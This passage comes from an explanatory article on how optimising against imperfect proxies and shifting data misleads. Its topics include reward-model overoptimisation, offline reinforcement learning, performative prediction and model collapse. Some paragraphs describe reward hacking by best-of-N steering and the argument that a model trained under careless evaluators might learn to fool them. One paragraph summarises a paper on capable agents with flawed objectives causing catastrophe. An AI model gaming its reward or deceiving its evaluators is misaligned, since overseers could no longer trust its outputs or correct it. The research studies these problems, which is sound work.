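The last row resembles the search among designs. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for when such a reversal occurs. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers both follow bell curves. Correct answers have the higher mean, by $\Delta\mu$, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, by $\Delta\sigma$. The best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one at roughly

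$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\Delta\mu)^2}{2(\Delta\sigma)^2}\right)$$

With $\Delta\mu=1$, the reversal occurs at about 260 candidates if $\Delta\sigma=0.3$ but at only 7 if $\Delta\sigma=0.5$. A test with a few dozen candidates could therefore miss it when $\Delta\sigma=0.3$.

Selection can favour the group with the larger errors even when that group is rare. In a toy problem in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026), 2.3% of the candidates that passed a safety check were unsafe, and their scores had a much heavier upper tail. With 8,192 candidates, the selected candidate was unsafe 99.96% of the time, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20.

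Optimising a proxy can backfire even when it correlates highly with the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) derives a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

### Values of actions that nobody tried

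In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect reward from a fixed set of recordings, without trying anything itself. Many methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total later reward expected after action $a$ in state $s$. They repeatedly move this estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the recorded next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The maximum covers every possible action in $s'$, including those that never occur in the recordings. For these, $Q$ is an extrapolation, and taking the maximum picks out the overestimates. The update then passes the overestimate back to the earlier state. If the maximum adds 1 point of error at every state and $\gamma=0.99$, the errors add up to $0.99+0.99^2+\dots=99$ points.

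Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated the problem on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. In one comparison, they trained two agents at the same time with the same algorithm and the same data, but only one agent chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. An agent trained on an expert's recordings also failed, because it soon learned to take actions that the expert never took and whose values it overestimated.

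An agent that collects its own data can correct such mistakes. If it overestimates an action, it tries the action, gets a lower reward than expected and lowers the estimate. An offline agent can't test its estimates this way, so Fujimoto and colleagues restricted their agent to actions similar to those in the recordings and let it choose the highest-valued of these. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later found the same weakness on Atari games, where standard methods did worse than the policy that had collected the data.

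Recent robot systems can also run into this problem after training. Some generate many candidate actions from camera images and instructions, score each with a learned model, and carry out the highest-scoring one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as the number of candidates grew, this method increasingly picked actions whose predicted scores were too high.

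### Designs and decisions judged by the model that chose them

Chemists and materials scientists use learned models much like the engineer in the example. They train a model on compounds with measured properties, then search for a new compound with a better predicted property. Because they want a compound better than any in the data, the search strongly tends to move outside the data. If the model overestimates the chosen compound's property, a laboratory test would reveal the error, but a second prediction from the same model would not.

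Researchers who use models to assign people to services often lack such a test. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two estimated the gains with a predictive model instead of directly from outcomes.

To see how misleading this can be, Bastani and colleagues simulated matching refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They modelled the simulation closely on a published study but made it impossible for any matching to beat random assignment. The published method still produced an estimated employment gain of about 60%. Estimates in published studies range from 22% to 75%.

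A common safeguard is to split the data, choose the assignments with a model trained on one half and evaluate them with a model trained on the other. This removes the curse if the models' errors are only independent noise. But models trained on different halves can share a bias. Suppose 50% of refugees sent to one city find work, but only 10% of those with a certain background do, and few from that group have gone there. With so few examples, both models may predict close to 50% for the group. The whole group would then be assigned to the city based on the first model's predictions, and the evaluation with the second model would overestimate their employment rate in the same way.

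If the original assignments were random, researchers can evaluate a new assignment method without the predictive model. They look only at people who happened to be assigned where the new method would have sent them, and reweight their outcomes, much like the density-ratio method for covariate shift. These estimates are unbiased but can be very noisy. Bastani and colleagues' result doesn't mean that the published matching methods fail. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, the researchers behind one of those methods produced estimates of this kind that established gains.

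Statistical corrections for the curse are more trustworthy when the estimates are unbiased, as in a simple randomised experiment. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that even then, the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective.

### Reward models and the curve that turns down

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers optimise the language model's answers for high predicted reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences.

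They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the old one to produce the answer. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

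$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. By twice the peak distance, the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning, that happens at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

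Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Its curve has the same shape as the fertiliser curve, and they think the cause is similar. They attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which may be true only up to a point. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

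Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

Part of their argument is that the $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the data give no information about any others. If true rewards follow a bell curve, the best of $2M$ answers is on average at most $\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ standard deviations above the mean. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation. It implies that developers should let the model move further from its starting point when they have more data, but that this distance should grow slowly with the amount of data. Going from 10,000 comparisons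 to a million raises the limit on the gain by about 22%.

A decline isn't inevitable in practice. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on questions with checkable answers, choosing from up to 32 candidate answers per question. Clear declines were rare and all occurred in code generation. In another test with up to 256 candidates per mathematics problem, accuracy never clearly declined when the reward models saw both the question and the answer. When one of them saw only the answers, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. These results don't rule out a decline with more candidates. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models were consistent with light tails, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors had light tails too.

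### Pessimism and limits on distance

A pessimistic optimiser subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. If $\hat v(x)$ is the estimated value of option $x$ and $\sigma(x)$ its uncertainty, the optimiser picks the $x$ that maximises

$$\hat v(x)-\kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Among the 1,000 equally good designs, the best-looking near design gets $3.2-\kappa$ and the best-looking far one gets $7.5-3\kappa$, so a near design usually wins once $\kappa$ is above about 2.15.

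Suppose every estimate is within $\kappa\sigma(x)$ of the true value $v(x)$. Let $\hat x$ be the pessimistic choice and $x^*$ the truly best option. Then

$$v(\hat x)\;\ge\;\hat v(\hat x)-\kappa\sigma(\hat x)\;\ge\;\hat v(x^*)-\kappa\sigma(x^*)\;\ge\;v(x^*)-2\kappa\sigma(x^*)$$

The choice is therefore worse than the best option by at most $2\kappa\sigma(x^*)$. Large uncertainty about other options doesn't affect this bound, whereas a single bad overestimate can ruin an ordinary optimiser's result. But the guarantee fails if the uncertainty estimates are too small. A common estimate is the disagreement among several models trained on the same data, which can be small when all of them make the same mistake.

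Developers can also limit how far optimisation moves from the data. Best-of-$n$ is limited by design because it only returns answers that the original model produced. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that its KL divergence from that model is at most $\log n$. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had about the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't raise the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

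A limit on KL divergence may not help at all when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the probability that an answer's score exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$. Raising the probability of scores above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. If the scores instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would take a KL divergence of at least 50. With heavy-tailed errors, a model could therefore get a very high average score by exploiting rare, enormous errors while staying close to its starting point.

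Another option is to optimise less strongly. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested a rule that chooses a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. This helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a theoretical case for limiting the optimiser's capability. It considers an agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes, in a world where most possible outcomes are close to worthless to its designer. Under these conditions, a sufficiently capable agent brings about a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe, because extreme outcomes take skill to reach. An agent with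 the right intermediate level of capability avoids catastrophe and also produces valuable results. The conclusion depends on nobody correcting the objective along the way.

### Measuring again at the optimum

Testing the winning design is a direct way to find an overestimate. In the example with 1,000 equally good designs, a second, independent measurement of the winner would on average give its true value of 0, not 7.5. The measurement also gives the model data in the region the search has reached, so the next search is less likely to make the same mistake.

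For reward models, this means collecting new human comparisons of the optimised model's answers and retraining. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in each round and that distances add up. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining. New labels help only as far as they measure what people want, so if labellers prefer answers that merely look good, more rounds will reproduce that mistake.

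### When pessimism is unnecessary

Pessimism can also make an agent miss a better option. Ni and colleagues, whose long rollouts worked without an uncertainty penalty, illustrate this with two slot machines. In the recordings, the first pays out half the time and the second is never played. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays the first, even if the second pays out more often.

Their alternative is to train an agent to do well on average over many models that fit the data, and to let it adapt to what it observes in use. Such an agent can try the second machine before committing. Suppose it plays 100 times, spends the first ten on the second machine, then correctly identifies the better machine and plays that one for the rest. It wins about 47 times if the second machine pays out 20% of the time and about 80 times if it pays out 80% of the time, compared with about 50 if it only plays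 the first machine.

On 33 benchmark datasets, this approach performed about as well overall as the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best when the recordings came from poor policies, or from mediocre policies that had tried a moderate range of actions. When an expert made the recordings, there is less to gain from untried actions. The method still uses uncertainty to decide when to end a rollout. It also relies on the agent being able to try again after a failed experiment, which a grid controller may not be able to do if it causes a blackout.

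## Why is a system that reacts to a model harder to predict?

People change their behaviour when a policy changes or when they learn what a model predicts, so data from before the change may describe a relationship that no longer holds. Fertiliser, by contrast, acts on a field in the same way whatever the farmer expects from it.

The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. These models described how people had saved, invested or hired in the past. Lucas pointed out that these choices depend on people's expectations, which depend on policy. A new policy can therefore change the patterns a government used to predict that policy's effects. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

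For example, suppose that inflation reduces unemployment only when it is higher than people expected:

$$u=5-0.5\,(\pi-\pi^{e})$$

where $u$ is the unemployment rate, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is expected inflation, all in per cent. For years, inflation varies at random around 2%, and people expect 2%. The data then fit the line $u=6-0.5\pi$ exactly. A government that trusts this line might raise inflation to 6%, expecting unemployment to fall from 5% to 3%. That works for a while, but once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment goes back to 5%.

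This is concept drift caused by the decision that the model was supposed to inform. More data from the old policy wouldn't have revealed the problem, because expected inflation had never changed. Lucas recommended deriving people's choices from things that policy is less likely to change, such as people's preferences and firms' technology. As with extrapolation, the predictions then depend on assumptions that the old data can't confirm, including how people form their expectations.

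### People who adapt to a decision rule

A bank that scores loan applicants has a similar problem, because applicants can change their data to get a better score. Researchers call this strategic classification. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, simulated it with real credit records and a simple rule for how applicants respond. Suppose the bank's model gives a feature $x$, such as the number of open credit lines, a weight $w$ in its estimate of default risk. An applicant who changes $x$ to $x'$ lowers the estimate by $w(x-x')$ but pays a cost of $(x'-x)^2/(2\varepsilon)$, where a larger $\varepsilon$ means that change is easier. The applicant's best choice is

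$$x'=x-\varepsilon w$$

Applicants change a feature more if the bank gives it more weight. In the simulation, these changes don't affect whether they repay. If everyone shifted by the same amount, as the formula implies, the bank could compensate by moving its cut-off. The bank loses more when some applicants can change the feature more easily than others, because the feature then partly measures how good people are at gaming the score.

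Responding to a model isn't always gaming it, since an applicant who pays off a debt improves both the score and the chance of repaying the loan. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a less useful response. If a model predicts students' success partly from the number of books at home, families may buy books to raise the prediction.

The bank and its applicants are a small example of a complex adaptive system, in which many parts adjust to their surroundings and to one another. Attempts to control such systems often have unintended effects. A city that builds a highway to relieve congestion may attract enough new drivers to fill it. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people grew less cautious when cases fell and more cautious when they rose, which may explain why many policies had surprisingly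 little effect.

Some AI researchers argue that large neural networks are also complex adaptive systems, and that developers should expect similar trouble controlling them. A model that trains under careless evaluators might learn to fool them, then get better at it as the evaluators improve. These researchers argue that developers should begin with careful oversight, so that the model never starts learning to fool its evaluators. One objection is that a network's units, unlike drivers and firms, are not agents with their own aims, though a deployed network does interact with people and other software that adapt. A more pessimistic objection is that careful oversight won't be possible once models are much more capable than their overseers. The examples also leave out interventions that worked, such as vaccination, so they show that adaptation can defeat control but not how often it does.

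### Can a published forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because people would react to any authoritative forecast in ways that changed the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast and both lie in the same limited range. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount this reply in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*.

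Suppose electricity demand tomorrow will be 100 gigawatts if nobody publishes a forecast. If someone does, factories cut their demand by a quarter of a gigawatt for every gigawatt the forecast is above 80. If the published forecast is 100 gigawatts, factories cut 5 and demand is only 95. A forecast of 96 matches demand exactly, because factories then cut 4.

A correct forecast may not exist if the reaction to it is discontinuous. Suppose electricity demand would be 100 gigawatts, but factories together cut 10 gigawatts if the forecast is above 95. Demand is then 100 after any forecast up to 95 and 90 after any higher one, so no published forecast can be correct.

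### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues extended this idea to learned models, which make separate predictions for many people or cases. In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the distribution it predicts. This can happen without anyone manipulating a measure, which people do in some cases of Goodhart's law. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of drivers who congest a route by following a prediction that it is the fastest.

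The distribution map, $\mathcal D(\theta)$, gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that follows the deployment of a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's expected error after deployment is its performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where $z$ is a case and $\ell$ is the loss. Changing $\theta$ changes both the predictions and the cases. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected error on the data that follow its own deployment:

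$$\theta_{\text{PS}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Retraining a stable model on its new data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ. In one version of their example, a model predicts heads with probability $0.5+\theta$, and deploying it makes the true probability $0.7+0.25\theta$. (Half the tosses follow this rule, and the other half are its mirror image, with heads and tails exchanged.)

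| Model | Predicted chance of heads | True chance after deployment | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before deployment | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 77% | 77% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by 10 percentage points. It still has the lowest error because its prediction makes the coin's outcome more certain, and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A video site could likewise reduce its prediction error by making its viewers' tastes more predictable.

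### What repeated retraining does

Developers usually respond to distribution shift by retraining on recent data. Imagine a video site that predicts how many minutes people will watch a video and promotes the videos with high predictions. If the latest prediction is $\theta$, people watch for $10+a\theta$ minutes on average, where $a$ is the strength of the feedback. Each retraining sets the next prediction to the new average:

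$$\theta_{t+1}=10+a\,\theta_t$$

Starting from a prediction of zero, retraining gives these results:

| Feedback $a$ | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | Grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | Settles at about 6.7 |

The stable prediction is $10/(1-a)$, and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by $a$. Retraining therefore converges only if $a$ is between −1 and 1. At $a=1.2$, the formula gives a stable prediction of −50 minutes, which is impossible, and each retraining moves the prediction further above it. On a real site, the predictions would stop growing when people ran out of time, but the linear rule would have failed before then.

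Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. Let $\varepsilon$ be the sensitivity of the distribution map, which means that changing a model's parameters by some distance moves the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ times as much, measured by the Wasserstein distance. Suppose that the loss curves upwards in $\theta$ at a rate of at least $\gamma$, and that its slope changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in the data or the parameters. Each retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges to a single stable model if

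$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

For squared error in the video example, $\beta=\gamma$ and $\varepsilon=|a|$, which gives the same condition as before. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. When the loss also changes slowly with the data, the stable and optimal models are close together. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable models can be far from optimal without such conditions, and identifies cases in which developers can minimise the performative risk directly.

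A penalty on large predictions can control strong feedback. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that adding $\delta\theta^2$ to the squared error divides every update by $1+\delta$. With $a=1.2$ and $\delta=1$, the prediction settles at 12.5 minutes instead of growing forever. People then watch for 25 minutes on average, twice the prediction. But if the feedback is equally strong for every video, the predictions still rank the videos by their baseline appeal.

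The ranking can fail when the feedback varies between videos. With the same penalty, a video with a baseline of 10 minutes and $a=0.2$ settles at a prediction of 5.6, while a video with a baseline of 8 minutes and $a=1.2$ settles at 10.

### Choosing among models at random

The convergence theorem assumes that small changes in a model have small effects, and many real decisions violate this assumption. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. In data from Wisconsin public schools, the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off.

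In a simple example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5, and 1 if it is lower. If the model is repeatedly retrained on the latest data, its predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no single model is stable.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by choosing at random from a collection of models, called a mixture. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on the data the mixture produces. Suppose the developer in the example deploys a prediction of 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. Either way, the prediction is off by 0.51, so the average squared error is about 0.26. The best single prediction for these data is 0.5, with an error of 0.25. The mixture is therefore within about 0.01 of being stable, and moving both predictions closer to 0.5 shrinks this gap towards zero.

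Many common learning algorithms find such mixtures for any distribution map. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo proved that if the average regret per round shrinks to zero, an equal mixture of all the models deployed so far approaches stability. In the example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest gives predictions of 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, approaching 0.5.

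Each round requires deploying a new model, which can be slow and expensive. For general convex losses, the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it to 0.001 may take on the order of a million deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, found a method that needs about $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ deployments for a model with $d$ parameters and a gap of $\epsilon$. With ten parameters and the same gap of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. They also proved that when the feedback is weak enough for the original theorem, averaging the parameters of the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model.

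These results still require a convex loss, which large neural networks don't have. The new method would also be impractical for them, because the formula gives millions of deployments for a model with a million parameters.

### When outcomes are missing for rejected cases

All these guarantees assume that the developer sees the outcome of every case. A bank, for example, learns only whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, a problem known as selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining on accepted cases can end arbitrarily far from the stable model, even if nobody reacts to the predictions.

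In one example, every loan applicant would repay. Ninety per cent of applicants have $x=-1$ and the rest have $x=1$. The model estimates the chance of repayment as $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, where $\theta$ lies between zero and some upper limit, and the bank accepts anyone with an estimate of at least 50%. This model is too simple to give both groups a high estimate. With complete data, the best fit is $\theta=0$, which gives everyone 50%.

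If the bank starts with any $\theta$ above zero, it rejects the larger group. It then gets repayment data only from applicants with $x=1$, who all repay, so retraining pushes $\theta$ up to its limit. If the limit is 5, the model predicts that the rejected group has a 0.7% chance of repaying, and the bank never collects the data that would contradict this.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming a range of plausible repayment rates for rejected applicants and training the model against roughly the worst case in that range. The range is narrow for people who resemble accepted applicants. In a simulated loan market, this method came closer than the others they tested to the stable model that complete data would give. But the bank needs to know how much repayment rates can differ between similar people, which it can't work out from accepted applicants alone. It could estimate this by accepting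 a small number of applicants at random.

### Stable predictions can do harm

Stability means only that a model's predictions match the data that follow its own use. For example, a hospital might give intensive treatment only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 30%. In one group, 50% of patients would survive with the treatment and 10% without it. If the model predicts 10% for this group, doctors withhold treatment, 10% survive, and the new data match the prediction. If the model predicts 50%, doctors treat the patients, 50% survive, and the data match that prediction too.

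Both models are stable, but the pessimistic one leads to 40 more deaths per 100 patients, and retraining will never correct it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

A hospital that judged models only by their accuracy after deployment would choose the performatively optimal model, which here is the pessimistic one, even though more patients die when it is used. The pessimistic model's expected squared error is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$, compared with $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for the other model, because death is easier to predict when its probability is 0.9 than when it is 0.5.

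Acting on a medical prediction can also make it wrong. Valdrighi and colleagues mention a high-risk prediction that leads to early treatment and so prevents the disease. Suppose that 30% of a group develop a complication without treatment and 5% with it, and that doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. A model that correctly predicts 30% without treatment will seem to overestimate the risk, because the new data come from treated patients, only 5% of whom develop the complication. Retraining on these data lowers the prediction to 5%, doctors stop treating the group, and the risk returns to 30%.

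A model that predicts the outcome separately for each possible treatment avoids both problems. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest something similar for loans, where a prediction of high risk can lead to a high interest rate that itself makes default more likely. The bank could predict the risk at each interest rate. But a hospital can fit such a model only if it has data on similar patients with and without treatment. A strict cut-off doesn't produce that data, though a randomised trial would.

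### Models trained on their predecessors' output

Generative models, which produce text or images by imitating their training data, also change the data available to later models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites evidence that AI output has entered web pages, benchmark datasets and the annotations that developers buy from human crowdworkers. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model trains on the output of the one before. They found that rare kinds of data disappear and the output eventually has very little variety, which they call model collapse.

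Rare events disappear because samples are finite. If something makes up one in a thousand examples, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that copies the frequencies in that sample gives the event a probability of zero, so it never appears in later generations.

Variance also usually shrinks, even when every estimate is right on average. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to 100 samples from the previous one, using an unbiased estimate of the variance. Each generation then multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. But a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original, and such losses accumulate. After 1,000 generations, the variance is typically about 1/25,000 of what it was. The average over many runs of this process stays the same only because the variance becomes enormous in a few of them.

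This mechanism is slow when samples are large. With a million samples per generation, the variance would take about a million generations to fall by a factor of $e$. Large models are therefore more likely to collapse for other reasons. According to Shumailov and colleagues, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, or its training may be imperfect.

They also tested OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. They measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. They then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one, for up to nine generations. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original data, but the harm was minor when they kept 10% of it. The experiment probably exaggerates the loss of variety, because they generated the text with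 beam search, which favours likely continuations and so removes unusual text in every generation.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers don't normally throw away their old data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, cite this work as showing that the error stays bounded if each generation adds its output to everything collected so far. This happens because the batch in round $t$ is only about $1/t$ of the data, so its sampling noise adds about $1/t^2$ to the squared error, and these additions have a finite sum. For a bell curve, Turgeman and Tirer proved that the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its starting value, even if nobody adds more real data.

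Fresh real data can remove the error completely. Turgeman and Tirer mixed real and synthetic samples without labelling which was which, and proved that the estimates still converge to the truth if any fixed share of each new batch is real. But convergence becomes extremely slow when most of the new data are synthetic:

| Synthetic share of new data | Growth in total data needed to halve the squared error |
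|---|---|
| 25% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About $10^{15}$ times |

In the simulation, a pool of a million samples, 90% of them synthetic, was about as informative as 100 real samples, even though it contained about 100,000 real ones. Being able to identify the real samples would therefore have been very valuable.

Tests on an image generator partly agreed with the theory. Image quality rose above its starting level whenever some of the new images were real. With only synthetic images, it never improved, but it didn't keep getting worse either. When the synthetic share was large, the improvement eventually stopped, unlike in the theory.

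Hardt shows that this loop follows the same rule as the video site. If a share $\lambda$ of the next training set comes from the current model and the rest is real, each retraining multiplies the model's deviation from the real distribution by $\lambda$. The real data correspond to the fixed 10 minutes, and $\lambda$ corresponds to $a$. This calculation assumes unlimited data and perfect training, in which case a model trained only on its own output wouldn't change. Collapse must therefore come from sampling and fitting errors that the loop passes on.

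Other results are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with Turgeman and Tirer's result, because the proof concerns synthetic data with a fixed flaw, whereas the generator in their loop improves along with the data. *SynthSentry* (2026) lists experiments in which image generators, code models and language models all deteriorated after training on model output. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the outcome depends on more than repetition, including the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the size of the training sets.

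Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. If it means that models get steadily worse until they are useless, keeping the real data prevents it in the cases that researchers have analysed. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* uses a stricter test, under which a model has collapsed if it is significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the pool of a million samples had collapsed. Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models have kept improving dramatically, which is evidence against steady deterioration so far, but it doesn't show how much better the same models would be if all their training data had come from people.

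## How much accuracy do deployed models lose as the world changes?

Some models lose almost no accuracy when conditions change, while others become no better than chance. The most systematic evidence comes from experiments that test many models on both familiar and shifted data.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks. They tested each one on held-out data from its training distribution and on shifted data, such as newly collected versions of well-known photo collections, satellite images from later years, and animal photos from cameras in new places. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other on rescaled axes, the models fell close to a straight line, with an $R^2$ between 0.94 and 0.997 for most shifts. Models that did better on the original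 data also did better on the shifted data, regardless of their type, size or training time.

The stretching replaces each accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the inverse of the bell-curve function $\Phi$. Miller and colleagues explain the line with an idealised case. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points in a space with $d$ dimensions, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. A classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

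$$a=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

Now suppose a shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also pushes the two centres a distance $\beta$ in opposite directions, $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$, chosen at random. The new accuracy satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(a')=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

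In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen beforehand, so the last term is close to zero. That leaves a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$ for every classifier. With a slope of 0.7, the value in their simulation, the line gives these results:

| Accuracy on old data | Accuracy on new data | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 1.4 |
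| 90% | 82% | 1.8 |
| 95% | 88% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 5.2 |

The best model loses the fewest percentage points, but its error rate grows by the largest factor, from one error in a hundred to about five.

Developers can use the line to choose between models, but not to predict how large the loss will be. The slope depends on the shift, and finding it takes labelled data from the new conditions.

### When the line breaks or reverses

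The pattern failed on images of tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of hidden difference between equally good models in medical images.

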